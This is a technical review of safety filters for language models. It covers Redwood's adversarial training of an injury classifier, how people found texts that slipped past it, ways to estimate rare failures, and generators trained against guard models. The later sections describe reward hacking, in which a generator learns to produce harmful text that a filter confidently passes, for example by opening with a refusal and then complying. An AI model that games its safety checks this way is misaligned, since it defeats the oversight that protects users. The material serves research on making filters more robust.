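In adversarial training, researchers or people they pay search for harmful texts that a classifier misses, then label those texts and train the classifier on them. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood Research tried this in 2022 on the story filter described earlier, which blocks continuations in which a character is injured. The filter almost never failed on ordinary stories, but a contractor with suitable software could still get an injury past it in about half an hour.

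### Why injuries

The system reads three sentences of a story and writes a fourth. The fourth sentence fails if its most natural reading introduces an injury to a person or animal, or reveals that an earlier injury was worse than the reader would expect. Injuries include anything at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, as well as illness and death.

Ziegler and colleagues chose this task because people without special training can recognise an injury and a small model can learn to. That let them study much lower error rates than most classifier research does. The task shares the main difficulty of detecting toxicity, which is that harm depends on meaning. "Sliced" may refer to a person or to bread, and a story can imply a death without using a violent word.

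People agree far more about what counts as an injury than about what counts as toxic, which limits the analogy between the two kinds of filter. Two labellers disagreed on only 391 of about 100,000 test texts. Nearly all the texts were harmless, so most of this agreement would arise by chance, but a rough correction for chance still gives an agreement coefficient of about 0.92, compared with 0.49 for the raters of DeepMind's unfiltered model. Injuries also raise few of the questions about dialect, group names and audience that complicate toxicity. A toxicity filter built the same way would probably do worse.

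The generator was GPT-Neo, an open model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on an archive of fan fiction. They used only the alphabetically first part of the archive, so the training data included a lot of text about the teenage spy Alex Rider.

### Three rounds of training on misses

The classifier was DeBERTa-v3-large, a language model with 304 million parameters. The researchers trained the first version on 166,210 labelled texts, about 10% of them injurious. Only 2.4% of the generator's ordinary continuations contain an injury, so they used keyword rules to pick archive passages where the next sentence looked violent. They replaced that sentence with one from the generator and had people label the result. In training, the researchers treated texts that labellers marked "unsure" as injurious.

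They then ran three rounds of adversarial training, each with a different source of new texts.

| Source | Texts added to the training data | Labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| People writing without help | 1,492 | 46% |
| GPT-3's paraphrases of those texts | 12,514 | 21% |
| People rewriting texts with software help | 4,904 | 62% |

Each of these texts had to get past a classifier to be collected, which meant scoring below 0.05 in the rounds where people wrote them. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. They removed one ordinary story for each text they added, so that later classifiers could not improve just from having more data.

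Many of the supposed misses turned out to be harmless. Contractors writing without help were meant to submit only texts they believed were injurious, but fewer than half were labelled that way. The share was even lower for the paraphrases. GPT-3 sometimes left out the injury when it reworded a text, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier passed, which favoured those without an injury.

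### Setting the threshold by quality

Ziegler and colleagues set the filter's threshold as strictly as they could without making the stories noticeably worse, whereas many developers choose a threshold by its error rates on labelled texts.

To measure quality, Redwood's researchers showed contractors pairs of continuations of the same prompt, all from the unfiltered generator, and asked them to pick the better one or call it a tie. The researchers could then simulate any threshold by counting only the continuations that scored below it and calculating how often those won. A tie counted as half a win, and if no continuation of a prompt passed, the filter lost that comparison. A result of 50% means filtering has no effect on quality.

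Redwood chose the lowest threshold at which the 95% confidence interval for this figure stayed above 48%. The thresholds for the four classifiers were between 0.0017 and 0.0021, so the filter rejects a sentence if the classifier assigns even about a 1 in 500 chance that it describes an injury.

With a threshold this low, the final classifier rejected 24.5% of the harmless continuations in the test set, and about nine in ten of its rejections were false alarms. During regeneration it rejected 50–60% of drafts, so the system needed 2 to 2.5 drafts for each sentence it accepted. Yet when contractors compared filtered and unfiltered output on 5,000 new prompts, they preferred the final classifier's output 49.4% of the time, give or take 0.7 points. The small shortfall from 50% may come from prompts that got no answer. If 1.2% of prompts got none, the figure would be 49.4% even if every accepted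 sentence were as good as an unfiltered one.

The strict threshold is practical because the generator can try again when the filter rejects its text. Rejecting a quarter of harmless text then mainly adds computing time, provided that the generator can easily write something else. A story can continue in thousands of ways, most of them without injury, but this filter would reject any accurate answer to a question about how a historical figure was murdered. Ziegler and colleagues attribute much of their reliability to the strict threshold and say that others need to test whether it works as well for open-ended generation generally. Their contractors compared single sentences, so the test couldn't show whether the filter would make a whole story dull.

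### Two misses in 2,447

To test the filters, the researchers collected 100,033 new continuations without selecting for violence. At least two people labelled each one, and a third decided disagreements. Of the continuations, 2,447 contained an injury. The last column shows the estimated leak rate with regeneration, weighted as described earlier, and the researchers' 95% intervals.

| Classifier | Misses among 2,447 | Harmless text rejected | Leaks per 100,000 outputs |
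|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stories only | 2 | 25.5% | 3.0 (0 to 7.0) |
| With unassisted texts added | 3 | 27.0% | 4.9 (0 to 10.0) |
| With paraphrases also added | 2 | 27.8% | 3.4 (0 to 8.0) |
| With software-assisted rewrites also added | 2 | 24.5% | 2.2 (0 to 5.6) |

The final classifier's miss rate was 2 in 2,447, or about 82 in 100,000, while its leak rate was 2.2 in 100,000. Both figures come from the same two misses, but the leak rate is much lower because few of the continuations contain an injury. If the classifier were applied with the same error rates to a collection of war stories where half the continuations contained an injury, its leak rate would be about 108 in 100,000.

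Two misses are too few to pin down either rate. The exact 95% interval for the miss rate contains every value that the count of two does not make implausible. Its upper end is the rate at which a sample this size would contain two or fewer misses only 2.5% of the time. If the expected number of misses is λ, the chance of two or fewer is close to

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2),

which falls to 2.5% at λ = 7.2. Dividing by 2,447 gives 0.30%. At the lower end, two or more misses would occur only 2.5% of the time. That happens at λ = 0.24, or a rate of 0.01%. The true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 340.

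The researchers' intervals for the leak rate are narrower than this because they used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the observed data and recalculates the rate each time. With only two misses in the data, about 13.5% of those samples contain neither, so the intervals start at zero even though the observed misses show that the true rate is above zero. For the final classifier, the exact method gives an upper limit of nearly 10 leaks per 100,000 if all prompts have equal weight, compared with 5.6 from the bootstrap.

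A test with no misses at all still leaves some uncertainty. If the true miss rate is p, a sample of n injurious texts contains no misses with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When the miss rate p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95% upper bound after n injurious texts with no misses is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A perfect score on 2,447 injurious texts would show only that the miss rate was probably below 0.12%. To lower the bound to 1 in 10,000, the researchers would need a perfect score on 30,000 injurious texts. Since only 2.4% of continuations contain an injury, people would have to label about 1.2 million continuations to find that many.

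The test therefore couldn't show whether adversarial training had helped on ordinary stories. If training had cut the expected number of misses from two to one, the classifier would still have missed two or more texts 26% of the time.

With so few misses, the labels matter as much as the statistics. Together, the four classifiers missed four different texts, only one of which the researchers judged clearly injurious. That text implied that someone called Alex had died, and the final classifier caught it. The final classifier missed two of the others. One described a man who might have been hurt or might have been drunk, and the other hinted at a death long ago. The test set's labellers had to mark such texts as injurious or not, because a misunderstanding with the labelling company left them without an "unsure" option.

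Labelling errors can also make the count of misses too low. If the labellers had overlooked just 1% of the injuries, or about 25 texts, the count would leave out any of those that the classifier also passed.

### People searching for misses

The researchers then paid contractors to look for texts that contained an injury but scored below the strict threshold. Some contractors had software that suggested edits and showed how the classifier responded to the edits they made. The table gives the average time to find one miss, with 95% confidence intervals.

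| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the software | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the software | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The training doubled the work human adversaries had to do to find a miss, but finding one still wasn't hard. By contrast, at a leak rate of 2.2 in 100,000, someone sampling the filter's accepted output at random would need to read about 45,000 sentences to find one, which would take about 126 hours at ten seconds a sentence.

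A random test measures average-case reliability, in which each kind of text counts according to how often it occurs. Searchers test worst-case reliability because they can concentrate on the kinds of text that the classifier handles badly. Suppose the classifier always misses one kind of text, which makes up 1 in 10,000 injurious texts. Those misses add only 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate, and a random sample of 2,447 injurious texts has a 78% chance of containing no text of that kind. But a searcher who discovers it can get every further text of that kind past the filter. Testing more random texts narrows the confidence interval for the average miss rate but doesn't limit what a searcher can achieve.

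The search times measure only how hard the classifier was to fool, because the contractors could edit both the prompt and the continuation. A user of the finished system would write only the prompt and would depend on the generator to produce the injury.

Search times also depend on the searchers and on what they count as success. The texts the contractors found tended to be borderline, especially against the later classifiers. One researcher rated ten texts written against each classifier, without knowing which classifier each had fooled, and found the injuries somewhat less blatant in those written against classifiers with more training. But the worst failures may not have been rare, because another member of the team searched with the same software for about an hour and found a text in which a character unmistakably dies.

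The later classifiers caught many of the texts that had fooled earlier ones. Texts written to fool the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there before the training.

### What Redwood concluded

In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, posted in September 2022, Daniel Ziegler (dmz, 2022) wrote that the tone of the team's original announcement was too positive. The team had aimed for a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell, and had fallen well short. Random sampling still turned up failures, and training had not measurably reduced them. After the paper was finished, a colleague found another blatant injury in about 40 minutes, to which the classifier gave a probability of 0.10%.

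A follow-up check suggested that the classifier had learned little from the texts it was trained on. With a threshold of 0.5, it passed more than 99% of the software-assisted rewrites held back for validation, even though people had labelled most of them injurious. At the strict threshold of about 0.002, it missed few of them. Much of the protection therefore came from rejecting anything even slightly suspicious. Some of the rewrites may never have been able to pass the strict filter, because contractors collecting training data only had to get the score below 0.05.

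dmz also suspected that part of the measured improvement was narrower than it looked. The classifier may have learned to recognise the odd style of texts written to fool it, and become suspicious of that style without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. The doubled search times cannot rule this out, because the contractors tested the final classifier with the same kind of rewriting that had supplied its training data.

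He attributed some of the shortfall to how the team ran the project. It told contractors to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious. This led them towards borderline cases, so the classifier saw few blatant failures in training. The team also updated the classifier only once while collecting the software-assisted texts, so contractors could reuse a successful trick many times. Retraining after each small batch would have forced them to look for new ones. Because of these choices, he did not consider the result good evidence that adversarial training cannot work.

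Model size may also have mattered. A reader of the post, Quintin Pope, found that the much larger GPT-3 recognised the injury in a blatant example when he asked it to go through the text step by step. A member of the team replied that this was unsurprising, because the search had targeted a different model. A fair comparison would require starting a new search against GPT-3 and measuring how long it took.

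More recent tests of deployed systems use the same measure. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about 40 times as long to find a general way around the second model's safeguards against biological misuse. That is a far bigger improvement than Redwood's doubling, but biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas. The institute also found such a method for every system it tested, and it reports that safeguards for other kinds of request or from other developers can be much weaker. These safeguards may include more than an output filter, so the comparison with Redwood's classifier is only rough.

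### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Since 2022, researchers have looked for ways to measure rare failures without labelling millions of texts. Most methods make the failure happen more often, then correct for the increase. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) compares this with adversarial training, which also focuses on the cases most likely to go wrong.

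The standard correction is importance sampling. The researcher draws texts from a second model that fails more often than the first. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x) / q(x).

Here k is the number of samples, h(x) is 1 if the text x is a failure and 0 otherwise, and p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and the second model assign to x. Suppose the original model writes a certain harmful sentence once in a million tries and the second model writes it once in a hundred. Each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. If the sentence appears 10 times in 1,000 samples, the estimate is 10 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in a million, which is the original model's true rate.

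*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* obtains the second model by steering the original's internal representations towards unsafe answers. With 500 samples per request, the method can estimate harm rates of around 1 in 10,000. Plain sampling needs 10 to 20 times as many samples. A low harm rate for one wording of a request doesn't mean the rate will be low for other wordings. The researchers reworded each request 25 times without trying to attack the model. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording.

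*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the model's weights to make a second model, and estimates the probability of events as rare as one in a billion. For the rarest events tested on GPT-2, 95% of the estimates were within an average factor of about 16 of the true rate. Each estimate used 128 samples once the second model had been trained. The estimates are imprecise, but plain sampling with the same number of samples would almost certainly return zero. The paper tested simple events that a program could check, such as whether a particular token appeared, in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters.

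Importance sampling can miss blind spots. If the second model rarely produces a kind of failure that the original does produce, the samples will probably contain no example of it and the estimate will be too low. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards unfinished texts that seem likely to end in a failure.

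Ziegler and colleagues had suggested a related technique, adaptive multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. If one text in ten reaches a first level of danger, and one in ten of those reaches the next, six such steps can estimate a probability of one in a million without anyone having to wait for a one-in-a-million event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) adapted the technique to the internal activations of very small language models, with one to four layers. Their version was often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but a rival method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized heavily. An operator deciding whether a filter is safe to release may well prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

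Another approach uses a small test to predict the worst request in a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of a bad answer for each test request, then extrapolated from the ten highest. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. The method assumes that later requests come from the same source as the test requests, so it covers people who try many requests like those tested, but not someone who learns from each failure and changes tactics.

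None of these studies measures how often harmful text gets past an output filter. To measure this, researchers would have to count the harmful texts that the filter accepts, so they need another way to identify harm. Redwood paid people to label every text in its test set. The newer methods still need a label for each sample, and for harmful answers they get it from an automatic judge, which may miss the same texts as the filter.

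## Generators trained against the filter they will face

Redwood paid contractors to look for text that its filter missed. A generator can also learn to write harmful text that a filter misses if the filter rates its answers during reinforcement learning. The generator writes several answers to a prompt, the filter rates them, and the training software adjusts the generator's weights to make the higher-rated answers more likely. When Qwen3Guard supplied the ratings, however, Qwen3-4B mostly learned to refuse.

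### Selection and training

Regeneration and best-of-N choose among texts the generator would have written anyway, and they leave the generator unchanged. Training changes the generator, so what it learns on one prompt affects its answers to others.

In theory, though, the two can produce the same outputs. Developers usually penalise the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability / original probability) over the texts the new generator writes. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the best possible result of such training. The ideal generator writes a text x with probability

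p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z,

where p(x) is the original probability, r(x) is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reward is 1 for a text that passes the filter and 0 for one that doesn't. Passing texts keep their original proportions, and rejected texts lose weight by a factor of e^(−1/β). This is the formula for Welbl and colleagues' filtered system, with ε = e^(−1/β). If the penalty is weak, ideal training gives the same outputs as regenerating until something passes.

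On the hard prompt from the earlier calculations, a system that refused after one failed try showed harmful text 9.5% of the time. After ideal training, the first draft always passes, and it is harmful 66% of the time. The operator still allows only one try, but the training has the same effect as unlimited retries. The unchanged classifier now misses 100% of this generator's harmful text, because the generator no longer writes anything the classifier would flag.

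Real training can also make a generator often write texts that it would almost never have written before. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites a proof that best-of-N shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for four drafts. In a safety-training experiment in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), the divergence typically reached 0.27 to 0.40 per token, or at least 27 over a 100-token answer. Best-of-N would need more than 500 billion drafts to reach that divergence. Much of the shift was probably towards refusals, so a large divergence is not evidence of evasion.

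### Boundary Guidance

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a generator to avoid rejection often pushes its outputs' scores close to the threshold, where the classifier is least reliable, and so increases both misses and false alarms. Their method, Boundary Guidance, instead rewards outputs for scoring far from the threshold on either side.

They support this with a short theorem. Let U₀(t) be the average value of showing outputs with score t, and U₁(t) the average value of rejecting them. Assume that U₀ never rises as t increases, that U₁ never falls, and that the two are equal at the threshold. Then showing an output that scores below the threshold is worth at least as much as showing one at the threshold, and rejecting an output that scores above it is worth at least as much as rejecting one at the threshold. The value of the better decision is therefore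 lowest at the threshold.

For example, suppose that an output with score t is harmful with probability t, and that a correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one −1. Showing the output is worth (1 − t) − t = 1 − 2t on average, and rejecting it is worth 2t − 1. The larger of these is |2t − 1|, which is twice the distance from a threshold of 0.5. Ball and Haupt use this distance in their reward,

R = u + |t − 0.5|,

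where u is a separate model's rating of how good the answer is.

In the example, rejecting a harmful draft is worth as much as showing a harmless answer. If a rejection is instead always worth 0, a clearly harmful draft is no better for the user than a borderline one. The theorem still holds, because it allows U₁ to be flat, but it no longer justifies rewarding the generator for scores near 1.

Ball and Haupt trained four generators, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on 7,880 prompts. About half were jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and the rest were ordinary instructions and harmful questions. Llama Guard 2 provided the score t in training and filtered the outputs in the tests. GPT-4.1 then rated what the filtered system returned, from 0 to 3 for harmfulness and from 1 to 4 for helpfulness. Rejected outputs got the lowest score on both scales.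 The table shows average harmfulness, including for generators trained on only one part of the reward.

| Generator | Before training | Boundary Guidance | Only \|t − 0.5\| | Only u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, Boundary Guidance cut average harmfulness from 0.19 to 0.04 and barely changed average helpfulness, which went from 2.72 to 2.75. On directly harmful questions, helpfulness fell from 2.87 to 2.69. The smallest model scored 0.01 for harmfulness when trained only on |t − 0.5|, but it did so by learning to refuse nearly everything, and its helpfulness on harmless prompts fell from 3.14 to 1.24.

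### Whether the experiments show the drift

Ball and Haupt did not train any generator only to avoid rejection, so their results can't show that such training pushes outputs towards the threshold. They compared Boundary Guidance with untrained generators and with generators trained only on u. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on u alone reduced harmfulness as much as Boundary Guidance did. Gemma-2-9B was the only model for which training on both u and distance from the threshold clearly reduced harmfulness more than training on u alone. Each result comes from a single training run.

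The method moves outputs' scores away from the threshold. On jailbreak prompts, 13% of Qwen2.5-7B's outputs scored between 0.1 and 0.9 before training, and 3% afterwards.

The reward probably determines whether ordinary training would move outputs the other way. If the reward is 1 for passing and 0 for failing, an output that scores 0.49 gets the same reward as one that scores 0.01. A generator that is also rewarded for doing what the user asks may then stop lowering the score once it is just below the threshold. If the reward is 1 minus the toxicity score, lowering the score further still increases the reward.

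Below the threshold, |t − 0.5| is the same as 0.5 − t, so Boundary Guidance gives the generator the same incentive there as a plain reward for low scores. The two rewards differ only above the threshold, where Boundary Guidance gives higher rewards to more obviously harmful text.

### Harmful text that scores confidently safe

The theorem's assumptions are reasonable if the chance of harm rises with the score, which is how Ball and Haupt justify them, but a blind spot in the filter can break that pattern. A veiled insult that scores 0.02 earns 0.48 of a possible 0.5 for its distance from the threshold, as much as a harmless remark with the same score. Rewording an insult so that its score falls from 0.45 to 0.02 raises the generator's reward by 0.43 and makes the insult harder to catch with a stricter threshold.

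The theorem also describes a fixed generator. It compares the average value of outputs at different scores, so it doesn't imply that lowering a particular output's score makes that output better. Training can change how many of the outputs at each score are harmful. If a generator learns to write veiled insults, an output that scores 0.02 is more likely to be harmful than before.

Ball and Haupt acknowledge that their method may produce more text that the classifier confidently misjudges. Their results for Qwen2.5-14B suggest that most of the harm left after training came from such text. On jailbreak prompts, the share of outputs scoring between 0.1 and 0.9 fell from 8% to less than 0.5%, while average harmfulness fell from 0.20 to 0.05. Even if every output in that middle range had passed the filter and received the maximum harmfulness rating of 3, they would have added at most 0.005 × 3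 = 0.015 to the average. The filter blocked anything above 0.9, so at least two-thirds of the remaining harm must have come from outputs that scored below 0.1. The untrained model may have had just as many of these misses, so training did not necessarily increase them.

Another of their experiments shows the risk of relying on the filter to stop obviously harmful text. When a classifier judged the prompt unsafe, they rewarded the generator for answers with higher harm scores, hoping the filter would catch them more easily. The filter blocked 305 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, up from 33, but average harmfulness also rose, from 0.14 to 0.27. The generator wrote so much more harmful text that more of it got through despite the extra rejections.

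### A pass/fail reward and a probability reward

Lee and colleagues compared a reward for passing a safety judge with a reward for lowering the harm score it gives. The judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of a written verdict. In the pass/fail version, a response to a harmful prompt earned 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. In the probability version, it earned 1 minus that probability. Two other models, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, also checked the responses for harm but did not affect the reward.

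The researchers counted a confident miss when one of these models classified a response as harmful and Jev put the probability of harm at about 0.07 or less. Jev already made such errors before training, confidently passing 30 of 267 harmful responses in a human-labelled test set, but it never confidently flagged a harmless one.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, using Qwen3Guard's labels, and compares the first 50 of 300 training steps with the last 150. Each figure is a share of all responses to harmful prompts.

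| Reward and run | Harmful, early | Harmful, late | Confident misses, early | Confident misses, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first run | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Probability, second run | 13.9% | 4.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Pass/fail, first run | 17.1% | 16.5% | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Pass/fail, second run | 19.5% | 12.4% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

With the probability reward, confident misses became rarer, but other harmful responses declined faster, so in the second run confident misses rose from about an eighth of the harmful responses to a third. With the pass/fail reward, confident misses increased by well over half in both runs. A developer might not have noticed, because the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 29% to about 16%.

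The training method helps explain the difference. It compares eight responses to the same prompt, and the generator learns only from differences in their rewards. Under the pass/fail reward, all eight responses received the same reward for 92% of the harmful prompts, so the generator learned nothing from those prompts. A harmful response that scores 0.40 and a harmless one that scores 0.01 both receive 1. Under the probability reward they receive 0.60 and 0.99, so training favors the harmless one. Neither reward helps much when the harmful response also scores 0.01.

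These figures show that some harmful text ended up far from the 0.5 threshold, where Boundary Guidance would have rewarded it, but they don't measure how much gathered just below 0.5. The generator need not have found a new way past Jev. As on the hard prompt, when a generator produces less of the text that a judge rejects, the text that the judge misses makes up a larger share of the output.

Lee and colleagues also trained Llama on the probability from WildGuard, an open guard model. In one of two runs, the share of responses that Qwen3Guard classified as harmful fell from 8.8% to 0.4%. But according to gpt-oss-120b's labels, harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who used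 it alone to check the training would have missed the problem. The rise in the other run was smaller and not statistically significant.

These automatic counts probably overstate the number of confident misses. Two people labeled 200 responses from other runs with the probability reward. Of the 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had classified as unsafe or controversial, only 13% had a final human label of harmful. The raters agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. No one checked the pass/fail or WildGuard runs in this way.

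Across the whole sample, Jev confidently passed ten responses that people labelled harmful. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them. There are too few cases and too much disagreement to give a reliable miss rate, but the result suggests that using a stronger judge from another company may not reveal what the generator has learned to exploit.

### Where the scoring error lies

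Reward hacking occurs when a system raises its score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing better at the task. Wahi compares three ways this can happen: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs and revising its prompt. The study's numerical example has five possible outputs, each with a known probability, true value and score.

The most common output is worthless and makes up half the total. A good output, with a true value of 0.9, makes up 16%. One output in 200 has a true value of only 0.1 but gets a perfect score of 1. The table shows the results of applying best-of-N to these five outputs.

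| N | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Increasing N at first makes the good output more likely to be chosen. When N is larger still, the batch usually contains the rare, overrated output, which outscores everything else. In Wahi's idealised version of training, the true value similarly rises to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at the strongest setting. Keeping N small, or stopping training early, would avoid most of the damage.

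The same precaution fails with a different scoring error. Wahi's second scoring rule gives 0.90 to the worthless output that already makes up half of the total, so both training and selection make the results worse from the start. A toxicity classifier has this kind of error if it gives very low toxicity scores to a stereotype that the generator often repeats.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove a more general result about best-of-N. Under their assumptions, as N grows, average true quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. The increase in false acceptances with N in Rho and Lee's film-review test is one sign that selection has begun to favour the scoring model's errors.

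Because there is at most one turning point, Khalaf and colleagues can search for the best N. Their procedure, HedgeTune, requires outputs with both the ordinary score and an independent measure of true quality. For a toxicity filter, that measure would have to be reliable harm labels. If the labels came from a guard model that misses the same harmful text as the filter, HedgeTune could select an N at which harmful text was already increasing.

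Wahi also describes a production system in which an automatic judge rated how well a model explained its answers. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at finding defects did not change. An operator who keeps editing a generator's instructions until its outputs pass a toxicity filter could similarly raise the pass rate without making the outputs less toxic, even if no model is trained.

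### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proposes lowering the score of outputs that look unfamiliar. The method assumes that a scoring model is fairly reliable on typical outputs and less reliable on unusual ones, which best-of-N becomes more likely to select as N grows.

Their method trains a small network on ordinary outputs to predict the scoring model's internal representation of each one. The prediction error should then be small for familiar text and large for unusual text. The adjusted score is

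r(x) − λ × d(x),

where r(x) is the original score, with higher meaning better, d(x) is the prediction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu and colleagues call the penalty "caution".

They tested it with Llama-3.2-3B on problems with known correct answers, drawing up to 512 answers per problem. The small network had been trained only on answers to training problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics questions. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics, and BigBench-Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks of other kinds. The table gives the share of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

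| Selection method | GSM8K: best N / 512 | MATH-500: best N / 512 | BigBench-Hard: best N / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 79.3% / 71.5% | 11.5% / 8.5% | 17.3% / 1.7% |
| Original score and caution | 82.6% / 81.1% | 12.3% / 10.1% | 18.5% / 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% / 80.3% | 13.6% / 11.9% | 22.9% / 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the fall on GSM8K. On the other two sets, ignoring the original score worked better than combining it with caution. On BigBench-Hard, the most familiar-looking of 512 answers was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the highest-scoring answer. In one published example, the scoring model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved it to 996th.

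Yu and colleagues expect the method to carry over to safety, but they tested it only on reasoning tasks. An equivalent toxicity filter would add the penalty to the harm score, so unfamiliar text would need stronger evidence of harmlessness to pass. This could catch a rare phrasing the classifier wrongly scores near 0. It would do little about a stereotype in everyday words, which looks familiar and also scores low. The penalty could also cause more false alarms for dialects that were rare in the small network's training data.

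## Classifiers that judge text before it is finished

Most of the filters described so far score a complete sentence or answer. Chat services usually display an answer while the model is still writing it, so a filter that waits for the end must either delay the whole answer or judge text that the user has already read. Streaming classifiers judge the text as it is written, but unfinished text is harder to judge.

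A classifier that judges text before it is finished may miss harm that comes later. In *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), Li, Sheng and colleagues describe an answer that first says poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then offers a guide for people determined to do it anyway. Harmless text can also begin with words that look harmful. "Some people claim that immigrants are lazy" could open a rant or a rebuttal, and a classifier that has only that sentence must treat both the same way.

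A classifier trained on whole answers has a further problem with fragments, because it scores each one as if the answer ended there. Yu, Wang and colleagues found in *SentGuard* (2026) that this can cause many false alarms. On their own test set, Qwen3Guard's whole-answer version had an F1 of 95.3 on finished answers. When they ran it after every sentence, it flagged 45% of the harmless answers at some point, and Llama Guard 3 flagged 59%. This test set includes the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which may discuss a harmful request at length before refusing it. On XSTest, which contains both harmless questions that sound dangerous and harmful ones, Qwen3Guard flagged only 5% of the harmless answers.

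Repeated checks also give the classifier more chances to stop a harmless answer, since one flag is enough. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the filter would stop 0.1% of harmless answers with one check, 1% with ten and 18% with 200. The real increase is smaller because successive checks score nearly the same text, so their errors overlap.

Training a classifier on unfinished answers helps it catch harm earlier. Yu and colleagues trained their classifier, SentGuard, first on whole answers and then on answers cut off after various sentences. On WildGuardTest, a standard benchmark, the second stage raised the share of harmful answers caught in the first sentence from 54% to 83%. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of harmless ones.

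### One answer, checked at different points

Suppose a model writes an answer of ten sentences, each 20 tokens long, at 20 tokens a second. The seventh sentence is harmful, and the harm becomes recognisable at its twelfth token, the 132nd of the answer. The classifier makes no errors, and each check takes 36 milliseconds, the average that Yu and colleagues measured for SentGuard. The system can show text immediately or hold it until it passes a check.

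| Check and display | First text appears | Filter detects harm | Tokens the user has seen by then | Of these, from the harmful sentence onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token, shown immediately | 0.05 s | 6.64 s | 132 | 12 |
| Every token, held until checked | 0.09 s | 6.64 s | 131 | 11 |
| Every sentence, shown immediately | 0.05 s | 7.04 s | 140 | 20 |
| Every sentence, held until checked | 1.04 s | 7.04 s | 120 | 0 |
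| At the end, shown immediately | 0.05 s | 10.04 s | 200 | 80 |
| At the end, held until checked | 10.04 s, if harmless | 10.04 s | 0 | 0 |

Checking every sentence detects the harm 0.4 seconds later than checking every token. But if the system holds text back until it is checked, only the sentence check keeps the whole harmful sentence from the user. The token check releases 11 tokens of it before detecting the harm, because nothing in them was harmful yet. Holding back sentences is less useful when harm builds up over several sentences. If the seventh sentence completes an insinuation that began in the third, the user has already read the beginning.

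More frequent checks take more computing. A harmless 200-token answer with ten sentences of equal length needs 200 checks if the classifier runs after every token, ten if it runs after every sentence, and one if it runs only at the end. If the classifier rereads the answer from the beginning each time, it processes 20,100 tokens for the token checks, 1,100 for the sentence checks and 200 for the final check. It can avoid most of this repeated work by storing its intermediate results.

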